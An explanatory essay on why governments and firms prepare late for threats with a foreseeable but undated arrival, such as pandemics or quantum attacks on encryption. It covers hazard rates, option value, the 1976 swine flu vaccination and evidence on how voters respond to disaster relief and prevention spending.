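# Why institutions act late on threats with a foreseeable but uncertain arrival date

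## What does it mean to act late on a threat with no known date?

Experts can foresee some dangers years ahead but cannot say when they will arrive. Governments and firms often prepare for such dangers only once the harm is close or has begun. Researchers in political science, economics, psychology and law have tried to explain why.

A foreseeable threat with an uncertain date is a harm that informed people have given reasons to expect, but that could plausibly arrive at any time over many years. It differs from a surprise, which nobody had reason to prepare for, and from a fixed deadline such as the year-2000 computer problem, where everyone knew the date and only the repairs were in doubt.

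Four threats of this kind are well documented. Pandemics are worldwide outbreaks of infectious disease, and *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the great influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. Antibiotic resistance is the evolution of bacteria that survive the drugs used against them, which slowly removes treatments that much of modern surgery relies on. Sea-level rise lifts the starting height of every storm surge, until some storm overtops defences built for a lower sea. A quantum attack on encryption would use a new type of computer, which exploits the physics of very small particles, to break some of the codes that protect most digital traffic. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* treats the arrival of such a machine as a matter of "when" rather than "if".

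Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call threats like these "creeping crises". A creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems, develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by precursor events, draws uneven attention, and gets an insufficient response from the authorities. They contrast it with the "fast-burning" crisis, which has a clear beginning and end. Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) counts climate change, pandemics, resistant bacteria and cyber threats as creeping crises. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins describe a similar idea, the "predictable surprise". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* defines it as a problem that some people know about, that is getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, and that decision-makers have not made a priority or have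 responded to too slowly to prevent severe damage.

Both ideas describe the pattern well, but they can't be used to determine how common it is. Neglect is part of each definition, so a slow threat that a government handled in good time counts as neither a creeping crisis nor a predictable surprise. Testing whether institutions act late requires a measure that can also identify cases where they acted on time.

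### Lead time and hazard rate

Lead time is the time between deciding to prepare and being protected. Building a sea barrier or replacing the encryption in a national payment system can take a decade or more. The hazard rate is the chance that a threat arrives in a given year, if it has not already arrived.

Suppose a threat has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, and preparing for it takes ten years. The chance that it doesn't arrive in those ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So even an institution that starts today has about a 40% chance of facing the threat before its protection is ready. If it starts five years later, its protection won't be ready for fifteen years, and that chance rises to about 54%.

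With a fixed deadline, a planner can subtract the lead time from the date to find the last safe day to begin, but an undated threat has no such day. In the example, the first year of delay raises the chance of being caught unprepared by about three percentage points, from 40% to 43%, and each later year adds slightly less. No single year of delay looks decisive, but five years add almost fourteen points.

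The same sum for other hazard rates gives the chance that the threat arrives before protection is ready:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Start now, ten years' work | Start in five years, ten years' work | Start now, work cut to five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 32% | 12% |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 23% |
| 10% | 65% | 79% | 41% |

The last column matters because an institution can sometimes shorten its lead time, for instance by keeping a factory ready to make vaccine, and this can lower the risk more than starting earlier would.

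Real hazard rates fall within the table's range, though nobody knows them precisely. For a pandemic at least as large as COVID-19 that begins with a virus passing from animals to people, *Building new capacity for Africa CDC through The Journal of Public Health* cites a modelled chance of 2.5% to 3.3% a year, or 22% to 28% over ten years. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found from four centuries of recorded outbreaks that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza varied between 0.27% and 1.75% from 1600 onwards. The figures given for a pandemic like COVID-19 from the same study are hard to reconcile. Marani and colleagues put the chance of living through one at about 38% in a lifetime, which over 75 years would mean roughly 0.6% a year, while Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than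 we thought* reports the result as 2% in any year. Over a ten-year preparation, the first rate gives a 6% risk and the second an 18% risk.

No code-breaking quantum computer has been built before, so estimates of when one will arrive rely on opinion. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, whose averaged answers give a 28–49% chance of such a machine within ten years and a 51–70% chance within fifteen. At a constant rate, the ten-year figures equal about 3% to 6.5% a year, on either side of the 5% in the example. But the fifteen-year figures are too high for a constant rate. They imply that if the machine has not appeared after ten years, the yearly chance rises to about 7% to 10%. If the yearly chance does rise like this, a late start adds more risk than the table suggests, because the added years of exposure are the most dangerous ones.

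Drug resistance and sea-level rise fit the scheme less neatly because they worsen gradually and have no single arrival date. The hazard rate still applies to particular events within them, such as when a flood tops a given dike or a given drug stops being a safe first choice.

### Late on the evidence, and late in hindsight

People use "late" for two different failings. An institution is late on the evidence if, given what it knew or could have known at the time, the harm it should have expected from waiting outweighed the downsides of starting, including any lost option value (the benefit of keeping the decision open until it knows more). An institution is late in hindsight if the threat arrived before the protection was ready.

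Judging whether a government acted late by whether the threat caught it unprepared will often give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of a large group of governments start work immediately on separate threats like the one in the example, and the other half start five years later for no good reason. About 43% of the governments caught unprepared will be prompt starters that had bad luck, and about 44% of those that escape will be late starters that had good luck.

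People do grade this way. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) showed this with an experiment based on American negligence law. Under a rule Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Kamin and Rachlinski gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recorded hearing about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris jammed beneath it. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so under Hand's rule the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

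One group heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 6 of its 25 members (24%) wanted to. The other 51 people heard the same testimony as jurors and were told that the city had declined to hire anyone and a flood had followed. Of these jurors, 29 (57%) held the city liable. The judge warned about half of them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made little difference, as 56% of the jurors who received it held the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest.

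The percentages alone do not show which group judged the risk better. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the error might lie partly in foresight, because people might underrate what has not happened yet. But the testimony gives the committee some support. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years, or about 8%, and had never risen to the height of the bridge.

This was one small experiment with students, who decided alone and had no instructions on the burden of proof. A 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first reported the wider finding that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was. Attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But professional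 training does not seem to remove the effect. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found it in judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The bias is probably real, but its size in any given setting is uncertain.

A bad outcome can still be evidence of a bad decision, as the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence*. In the example of the imaginary governments, though, that evidence is weak. Learning that the threat caught one of them raises the chance that this government was a slow starter from 50% to about 57%. To judge with much more confidence, an investigator needs documents from before the event, especially the forecasts officials had and their estimates of what protection would cost.

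### What famous disasters leave out

Most writing on late action starts from a catastrophe and works backwards to the warnings. Boin and colleagues open with COVID-19, AIDS, the arrival of refugees in Europe in 2015 and the murder of a Dutch lawyer by organised criminals. In each case, the danger had already arrived.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained the problem with this method in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She examined a popular claim that repressing labour unions helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and had found repression in all of them. When Geddes scored repression in a much wider set of developing countries, including slow growers, the relationship vanished, because repression was just as common where growth was poor. A researcher who studies only successes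 can learn what they have in common, but not whether the failures share it.

The same holds for ignored warnings. Almost every disaster was predicted by somebody, so looking only at disasters makes it seem that institutions routinely disregard sound advice. This leaves out the disregarded warnings that came to nothing, which few people remember, and the harms that timely work prevented.

Warnings have a more mixed record when cases aren't chosen because they ended badly. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, using a list that an earlier researcher had made before the science was settled. According to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not, so dismissing all of them would have been right about four times in ten.

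Hansen and Tickner seem to reach the opposite result in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They were filling a gap in a European Environment Agency series whose first volume covered only missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and confirmed four, including the American response to swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

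Their count, however, measures something different from Mazur's. It includes a case only if regulators acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that there was no risk. This is a fair way to measure how often governments regulate unnecessarily, but it leaves out false alarms on which nobody acted, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. In those cases, doing nothing was correct. Mazur's tally is therefore a better guide to lateness, though a loose one, because a scare about a food additive is very different from a pandemic. Famous disasters make institutions seem late more often than they are, but no one has a good estimate of the size of this effect.

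When a threat has no known date, a long quiet spell does not mean the forecast was wrong, and some warnings that now look mistaken may only be early. For example, a threat with a 5% chance of arriving each year has a 36% chance of not arriving within twenty years.

### From warning to protection

Acting on a threat takes several steps, and an institution can be prompt with one and years late with the next. It accepts the warning, for example by adding the danger to an official list of risks, then writes a plan, spends money, and finally has the protection in place, such as a working barrier or new encryption running on the machines that need it. Watkins and Bazerman divide the work similarly, into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, according to West's summary in *Best In Brief*. Mobilisation covers both the spending and the finished protection, which are worth separating because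 the lead time falls between them.

Institutions often complete the first two stages and stop. A published strategy can then be mistaken for preparation, although in most cases it protects nobody until someone pays for the measures in it. Suppose a government accepts the warning about the 5% threat today, finishes its plan in two years, finds the money five years after that and then needs ten years to build. It is exposed for seventeen years, with a 58% chance that the threat arrives in that time. For the first seven years it is hardly safer than a government that never read the warning, unless the plan makes the later work quicker.

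Plans stall partly because of how governments divide the work. Encompass' *The twilight zone between crisis and risk management* distinguishes risk managers, who deal with defined threats of known probability and are under no time pressure because the threat has not materialised, from crisis managers, who work with great urgency once it has. A slow threat can remain between the two for years, when risk managers have a plan but no one is responsible for starting to spend. The wait ends with a trigger, which is the event, finding, deadline or order after which an institution commits money or makes rules.

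## When is waiting the right decision?

An institution that waits to prepare is not acting late if, on the evidence it had, it stood to gain more by waiting than it risked. The usual gain is information that could change the decision. Economists worked out how to value such information in the 1970s, when they were studying whether to build on wild land.

### The value of an open choice

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that its owner could preserve or develop. Development is irreversible, and nobody knows yet how much people will value the wild land later.

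Suppose developed land will be worth 50, and wild land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 80, with equal chances. The wild land is worth 40 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds now and gets 50. If the planner waits to find out, they get 80 half the time by leaving the land wild and 50 the other half by building late, which averages 65. The extra 15 is the option value. Waiting is the better choice as long as building early would have earned less than 15 in the meantime.

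In general, the option value is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the best average result of choosing before learning. If the developed land is worth D and the wild land is worth W, the option value is E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]), where E is the average over possible outcomes. It's never negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Dixit and Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to firms deciding whether to build a factory whose cost they could never recover. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that their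 option value and the earlier one are the same quantity, and stressed that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

There is a serious argument for delaying preparation when it is hard to reverse and better information may arrive later. A government can't recover the money it spends on a sea wall it turns out not to need, and an early choice may be the wrong one, as when researchers broke some of the encryption methods proposed as protection against quantum computers. But as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*, the original argument assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead. If an institution can learn only by starting the work, waiting also delays the learning.

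### When nobody can undo the harm

Irreversible harm is a reason to act early. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) weighs it against the benefit of waiting before spending money that can't be recovered. In its example, a government can spend $2 billion, which it can't recover, to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a lasting pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal chances.

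At 4% interest, the policy prevents damage worth $2.5 billion today, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years, and then acting only if the damage proves high, is slightly better. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected spending and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, a net gain of $87 million. If the pollutant fades by 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

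The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs often have the larger of the two effects, though he treats the question as open when the damage has a tipping point.

Pindyck also found that wider uncertainty can favour waiting even when it makes the worst case worse. If the later damage is either nothing or $40 a ton, the average is unchanged, but waiting is worth $506 million more than acting now. The government would adopt the policy in the bad case anyway, so the benefit of waiting comes from avoiding a policy it would regret in the good case. The example assumes that emissions stop as soon as the government acts, but many slow threats can't be stopped that quickly. In the bad case, a government that needed another ten years to build its protection would suffer the damage throughout those years.

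### A break-even hazard

A simpler example shows how high the hazard rate must be before waiting stops making sense. Preparation costs 10, the threat does 100 in damage if it arrives before preparation, and the interest rate is 4%.

Suppose first that the institution will learn nothing by waiting. Spending 10 next year is equivalent to spending 9.62 today, so waiting a year saves 0.38. Waiting also adds expected damage of 100 times the year's hazard, so acting now is better once the hazard exceeds about 0.4%.

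If the institution has a 20% chance of learning within the year that the threat is unreal, and so never having to prepare, the expected cost of preparing next year falls to 80% of 9.62, or 7.69. Waiting then saves 2.31, so the break-even hazard rises to about 2.3%. This is an average that includes the possibility that the threat is unreal. If the threat is real, the corresponding hazard is about 2.9%.

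| Chance of learning within the year that the threat is unreal | Break-even hazard if damage is 100 | Break-even hazard if damage is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 0.52% |

The example assumes that protection is complete and works immediately, that its price never changes, and that the damage is a known sum of money. It also assumes that the information is free and always correct, and that the institution considers only averages, so it treats a small chance of ruin like any other cost. Most of these simplifications make waiting look better than it is, although a falling price of protection would be another reason to wait.

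The modelled chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 was 2.5% to 3.3% a year, which is above the example's 2.3% break-even, and no study will show that pandemics aren't a real threat. Waiting for better information is therefore a poor reason to delay general pandemic preparations, unless they cost far more than a tenth of the damage they would prevent. It can be a good reason to delay a response to one particular virus.

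Lead time matters most when the hazard is rising. Suppose the hazard is 1% this year and rises by half a percentage point each year. If protection is immediate, a year's delay adds 1 in expected damage and saves 2.31, so waiting is right. If preparation takes ten years, the institution is exposed this year either way, and a year's delay leaves it unprotected in the eleventh year, when the hazard will be 6%. After allowing for interest and for the 28% chance that the threat has already arrived by then, the expected damage from delay is about 2.9, so the institution should start now. If the hazard stayed at 1%, the expected damage from delay with the same ten-year lead time would be only about 0.6.

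An institution with a long lead time should therefore consider how high the hazard will be by the time its protection is ready, which may be much higher than today. It can also take the slow or cheap steps early and delay the ones it can't reverse.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

The American government could have split the work in this way in 1976, but didn't. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, reconstructs what happened, drawing on official files and interviews with most of the people involved. They wrote it for the health secretary who inherited the programme.

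In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the dead man. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under fifty had no specific antibodies to the virus. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it was spreading between people. Searches elsewhere in America and abroad found no other outbreak.

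Many specialists were already expecting a pandemic. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years and that the next was due in 1979. When the CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March, most members privately put the chance of a swine flu pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer.

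David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that presented the choice as "go or no go". Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but Sencer used the same deadline for the decision to vaccinate people. Officials also stated the forecast with more certainty as it moved up the government. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, and the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

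Field trials showed that single doses worked poorly in children. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and vaccination couldn't begin until Congress made the government liable for injury claims. Vaccination started on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and nine states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no link. In late November doctors in Minnesota began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted mass vaccination.

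By then health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice the previous record for a flu season. The pandemic never came, and that autumn investigators found only one case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

The first analysis found that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about eleven times more likely, with a risk of 1 in 105,000 and a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a later estimate of a 7.6-fold increase, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Either estimate implies roughly 400 cases among 40 million vaccinated people, and the first analysis implies about 20 deaths.

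A threat with a 2% to 20% chance of arriving usually won't arrive, so the absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government could reasonably have ordered vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but they object to giving it to people without more evidence. The government could have stored the doses and started injections if a second outbreak appeared. That would have let it wait for more evidence before taking a step it couldn't reverse.

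Sencer replied that flu would spread too fast for any such plan to work. Air travel would spread it within weeks, immunity took two weeks to develop, and vaccinating the country would take two or three months. Thirty years later, he and Millar, who had managed the programme, still defended it. Their *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) argues that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

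The programme's pace gives this defence some support. In the second week of November it reached 6.4 million people, and at that rate it would have needed more than five months to vaccinate 150 million. Neustadt and Fineberg think a visible threat would have made everyone move faster, and sceptical state officials told them they could have finished within two months, but nobody can check this. Stockpiling would still have been a gamble in October, but a much better one than in March, because months had passed without another outbreak.

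The failure to reconsider is harder to defend. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether the assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said they hadn't, and that a pandemic was still possible but its probability was still unknown. By then most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely, but no one had given Ford a numerical estimate that could be revised down. This criticism doesn't rely on hindsight, because Alexander had raised the problem before Ford made his decision.

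The false alarm hurt the officials involved. In February 1977 Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, announced that he would appoint someone else to Sencer's post, partly because Sencer had led the CDC for over ten years and partly because swine flu had weakened his standing. Many of Sencer's colleagues thought he had lost his post for doing his job. Califano then made flu decisions in open meetings with outside experts and went back to recommending vaccine only for people at high risk. When he sought $15 million for a modest flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that the request came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new.

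The affair also had the useful effect of prompting staff at the CDC and two other health agencies to form a group in autumn 1977 to plan for the next pandemic in advance. Until then, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials had mostly planned for pandemics only after a new virus appeared.

### Telling a justified wait from neglect

An institution that says it is waiting for better information should be able to show that someone is gathering that information and that it has decided what finding would lead it to act.

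The first question matters because, as Fisher points out, waiting has option value only if it brings learning. In the worked example, removing the 20% chance of learning cuts the break-even hazard from 2.3% to 0.4%. A good answer includes who is doing the research, how much money they have and roughly when they expect results, not just a general hope that things will become clearer.

The second question is close to Alexander's. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger that everyone could understand in advance, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. London's flood plan for the Thames uses measured changes as triggers in a similar way. The finding that triggers action also has to come early enough to leave time for the work. If a sea wall takes ten years to build, waiting for a flood before starting is too late.

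In 1976 the CDC ran a surveillance centre around the clock, and it detected both the absence of swine flu and the rare side effect of the vaccine. But officials had never agreed what to do if months passed without cases. An institution that hasn't agreed which findings would lead it to act can wait indefinitely, because it can treat any new finding as a reason to study the threat a little longer.

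An institution with good answers to both questions may still be wrong to wait. If the hazard in the worked example were 5%, even an institution with excellent research and a clear trigger should start preparing now. Poor answers rule out option value as the reason for delay, though an institution may still have another good reason, such as a hazard so low that preparation isn't worth its cost.

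## Why do politicians and managers leave prevention unfunded?

From 1985 to 2004, the American federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. The value of waiting for more information can't explain much of this gap, because people already knew that hurricanes and floods were real threats. These disasters happen often enough, and in enough places, for researchers to measure how voters respond to each kind of spending.

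### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) collected results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for almost every American county, along with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake contingency plans. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote there.

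Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the 95% confidence interval, which runs from a modest penalty to a reward about a seventh as large as the one for relief, rules out a large one.

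Voters rewarded relief spending only when the money was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward prevention spending that was paid directly to them.

Politicians seem to have noticed that disaster relief wins votes. A county received 1.8% more relief, but no more preparedness money, for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the previous election. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had shifted towards relief partly because critics of its response to a 1989 earthquake and a 1992 hurricane focused on its failures to help victims. Between the 1988 and 2004 elections, federal relief grew from 11 cents to 59 cents for each dollar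 of damage. Relief on that scale also gives towns and homeowners less reason to pay for their own protection.

The evidence is weaker for an older claim, that voters punish leaders for disasters nobody could have prevented. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reported this effect for droughts, floods and a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) notes that critics have challenged the methods behind some of these findings. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reanalysed the shark attack case in 2018 and found little evidence that the attacks affected the vote. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the damage itself had no significant effect on the vote.

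### Where the 15-dollar figure comes from

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in a county. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per cycle, counted over the three years before an election, so a 0.105% reduction is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase is $6.7 million. The saving is therefore $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

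They then added the savings from later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and that protective works lose 6% of their value each year. Each cycle's saving is then worth about 68% of the one before, and the total is about $15.

The statistical margin of error is wide. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on damage implies a total saving of anything from about $3 to $27 per dollar. Several other features of the method probably push the estimate up:

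- It is an average over past projects. If governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.
- Governments often prepare just after a disaster, when damage would have fallen back to normal anyway. Controlling for earlier damage and relief reduced the estimated effect from 0.134% to 0.106%, but may not have removed all of this bias.
- States often matched federal grants, so a federal dollar may have bought more than a dollar's worth of work.
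- The calculation applies the 0.105% to all damage in the country, but in a typical cycle only about a third of counties received any preparedness money. A 1% increase on nothing is still nothing.

On the other hand, the damage figures cover only property and crops, not any lives that preparedness saved. Engineers who add up avoided losses project by project get lower ratios. The National Institute of Building Sciences, for example, estimated in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save about $6 per dollar spent. The true ratio could well be less than half of 15, but prevention would still have paid for itself several times over.

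### Short-sighted or badly informed?

Healy and Malhotra called voters "myopic", but their own tests count against the usual meaning of the word. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the last year before an election should have affected them more than spending over three years, and it didn't. Voters also didn't reward projects that began and ended within one term, as they should have if the problem was that benefits arrived under a later president.

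Impatience seems to matter a little. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The most patient respondents gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient. Disaster experience made no difference, whether measured by respondents' own reports or by records of damage and injuries in their home counties.

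One possible reason is that people who live through a flood learn that floods are bad, but not that preventing them is cheap. Bechtel and Mannino tested whether information would help by telling some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave preparedness just under $50 million on average, compared with about $44 million among people who had read nothing about preparedness or relief. The information therefore helped, but only a little given how strong the claim was, and respondents who read it still gave about half the money to relief.

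The uninformed group's answers may be more important. People in this group already wanted to spend 44% of the money on preparedness, while by Bechtel and Mannino's count the federal government was spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. If policy had followed these preferences, preparedness would have received more than ten times its actual share.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues on similar grounds that researchers have wrongly blamed voters. In the paper's 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. A smaller survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, found similar results.

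They also asked people how likely they were to vote for imaginary governors who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or declined to do so. Raising prevention spending won 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending. This is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's seemingly opposite finding from real elections, because everyone in the experiment knew what the governor had done, whereas few voters in a real election know how much an official has spent on flood defences. The experiment also left out most of the other issues that decide elections, so it probably overstates how many votes prevention would win.

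Referendums are a more realistic test, since the ballot paper tells voters what they would be paying for. Gilens and colleagues found that voters approved 82% of the disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures. Only 11 measures concerned prevention, so the difference amounts to less than one referendum. This suggests that voters don't single out prevention for rejection, although supporters can choose a favorable time for the vote. California's voters, for example, approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina.

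Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s, also suggests that visibility matters. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in these places than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it.

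Politicians may also misread voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Disaster victims are easy to identify and have an urgent reason to contact their representatives, while the people a new levee would protect may not know about it. Overall, poor information among voters and politicians explains the evidence better than public indifference to the future does.

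### How rational voters could punish prevention

Better information won't help if voters distrust politicians' reasons for spending on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who are fully rational and know that politicians spend too little on prevention. These voters still re-elect the politicians at very high rates, and would punish one who spent more. This can happen because only the politicians know their own motives.

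In a simplified example with invented numbers, a flood scheme costs voters 10 and saves them 15. Honest politicians, who make up 80% of the total, want the scheme only for its public value, while the other 20% would also profit from the building contracts. Voters can see the spending but not the motive. By election day the money has been spent, so a rational voter considers only who will govern better next. An untested challenger has an 80% chance of being honest.

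Suppose that 80 of every 100 incumbents are honest and 20 are self-serving. The self-serving ones always build the scheme, and the honest ones build it half the time. Then 20 self-serving and 40 honest incumbents build, so an incumbent who builds has a 67% chance of being honest. A challenger has an 80% chance, so voters remove incumbents who build. Honest incumbents who want to stay in office then stop building. Self-serving ones also stop if they value office more than the contracts, because building would now reveal that they are self-serving.

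No incumbent builds, so voters learn nothing about anyone's motives. They have no reason to prefer the challenger, so they re-elect the incumbent even though they know they have missed a net gain of 5. If an incumbent did build, voters would suspect corruption, because self-serving politicians have more to gain from taking the risk.

Voters would do better if they could promise in advance to reward prevention, but at election time it is in their interest to judge politicians' motives instead. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) reaches a related result in a model where voters may punish a leader for precautions they later consider wasteful. In that model, policy is closer to voters' interests when they judge the leader only on what happened than when they also consider what her choice reveals about her competence.

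An experiment by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues supports the idea that distrust of leaders reduces funding for prevention. Leaders told citizens how much it would cost to prevent a disaster, and could exaggerate the amount. Citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less when the leaders personally gained from excess contributions, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*

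Surveys provide less evidence of this suspicion. Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey did not consider the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief over prevention, and political trust did not predict answers in Bechtel and Mannino's. Election results can't settle whether voters are suspicious, because politicians in Gailmard and Patty's model avoid punishment by not spending on prevention. A near-zero effect of prevention spending on votes, like the one in the county data, is therefore compatible with both their explanation and voter ignorance.

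### The preparedness paradox

Even a politician whom voters trust may get no credit for prevention that works, because its success removes the evidence that it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* gives the example of a critic who called the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer exaggerated because the predicted wave of skin cancers never came. It never came partly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

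When a threat has no known date, most politicians who pay for protection leave office before the threat arrives. A threat with a 5% chance of arriving each year has an 81% chance of not arriving during a four-year term. If the work takes ten years, even a president who serves two terms will leave before it is finished, and a successor can save money by stopping it. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact, a federal programme to reduce disaster damage, in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme seems to have limited the damage there.

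Officials can also use the paradox as an excuse, because no disaster follows either a false alarm or a successful defence. If they say their precautions prevented a disaster, they need evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as the record of similar places that took no precautions.

### When governments invest anyway

Governments do sometimes impose costs today for benefits that will arrive after the next election. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied how Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States chose to pay for public pensions. He argued that leaders invest for the long term only if they are electorally safe enough to survive anger about the cost, believe the investment will bring society large returns, and have institutions that let them impose the cost on organised groups that would prefer others to pay.

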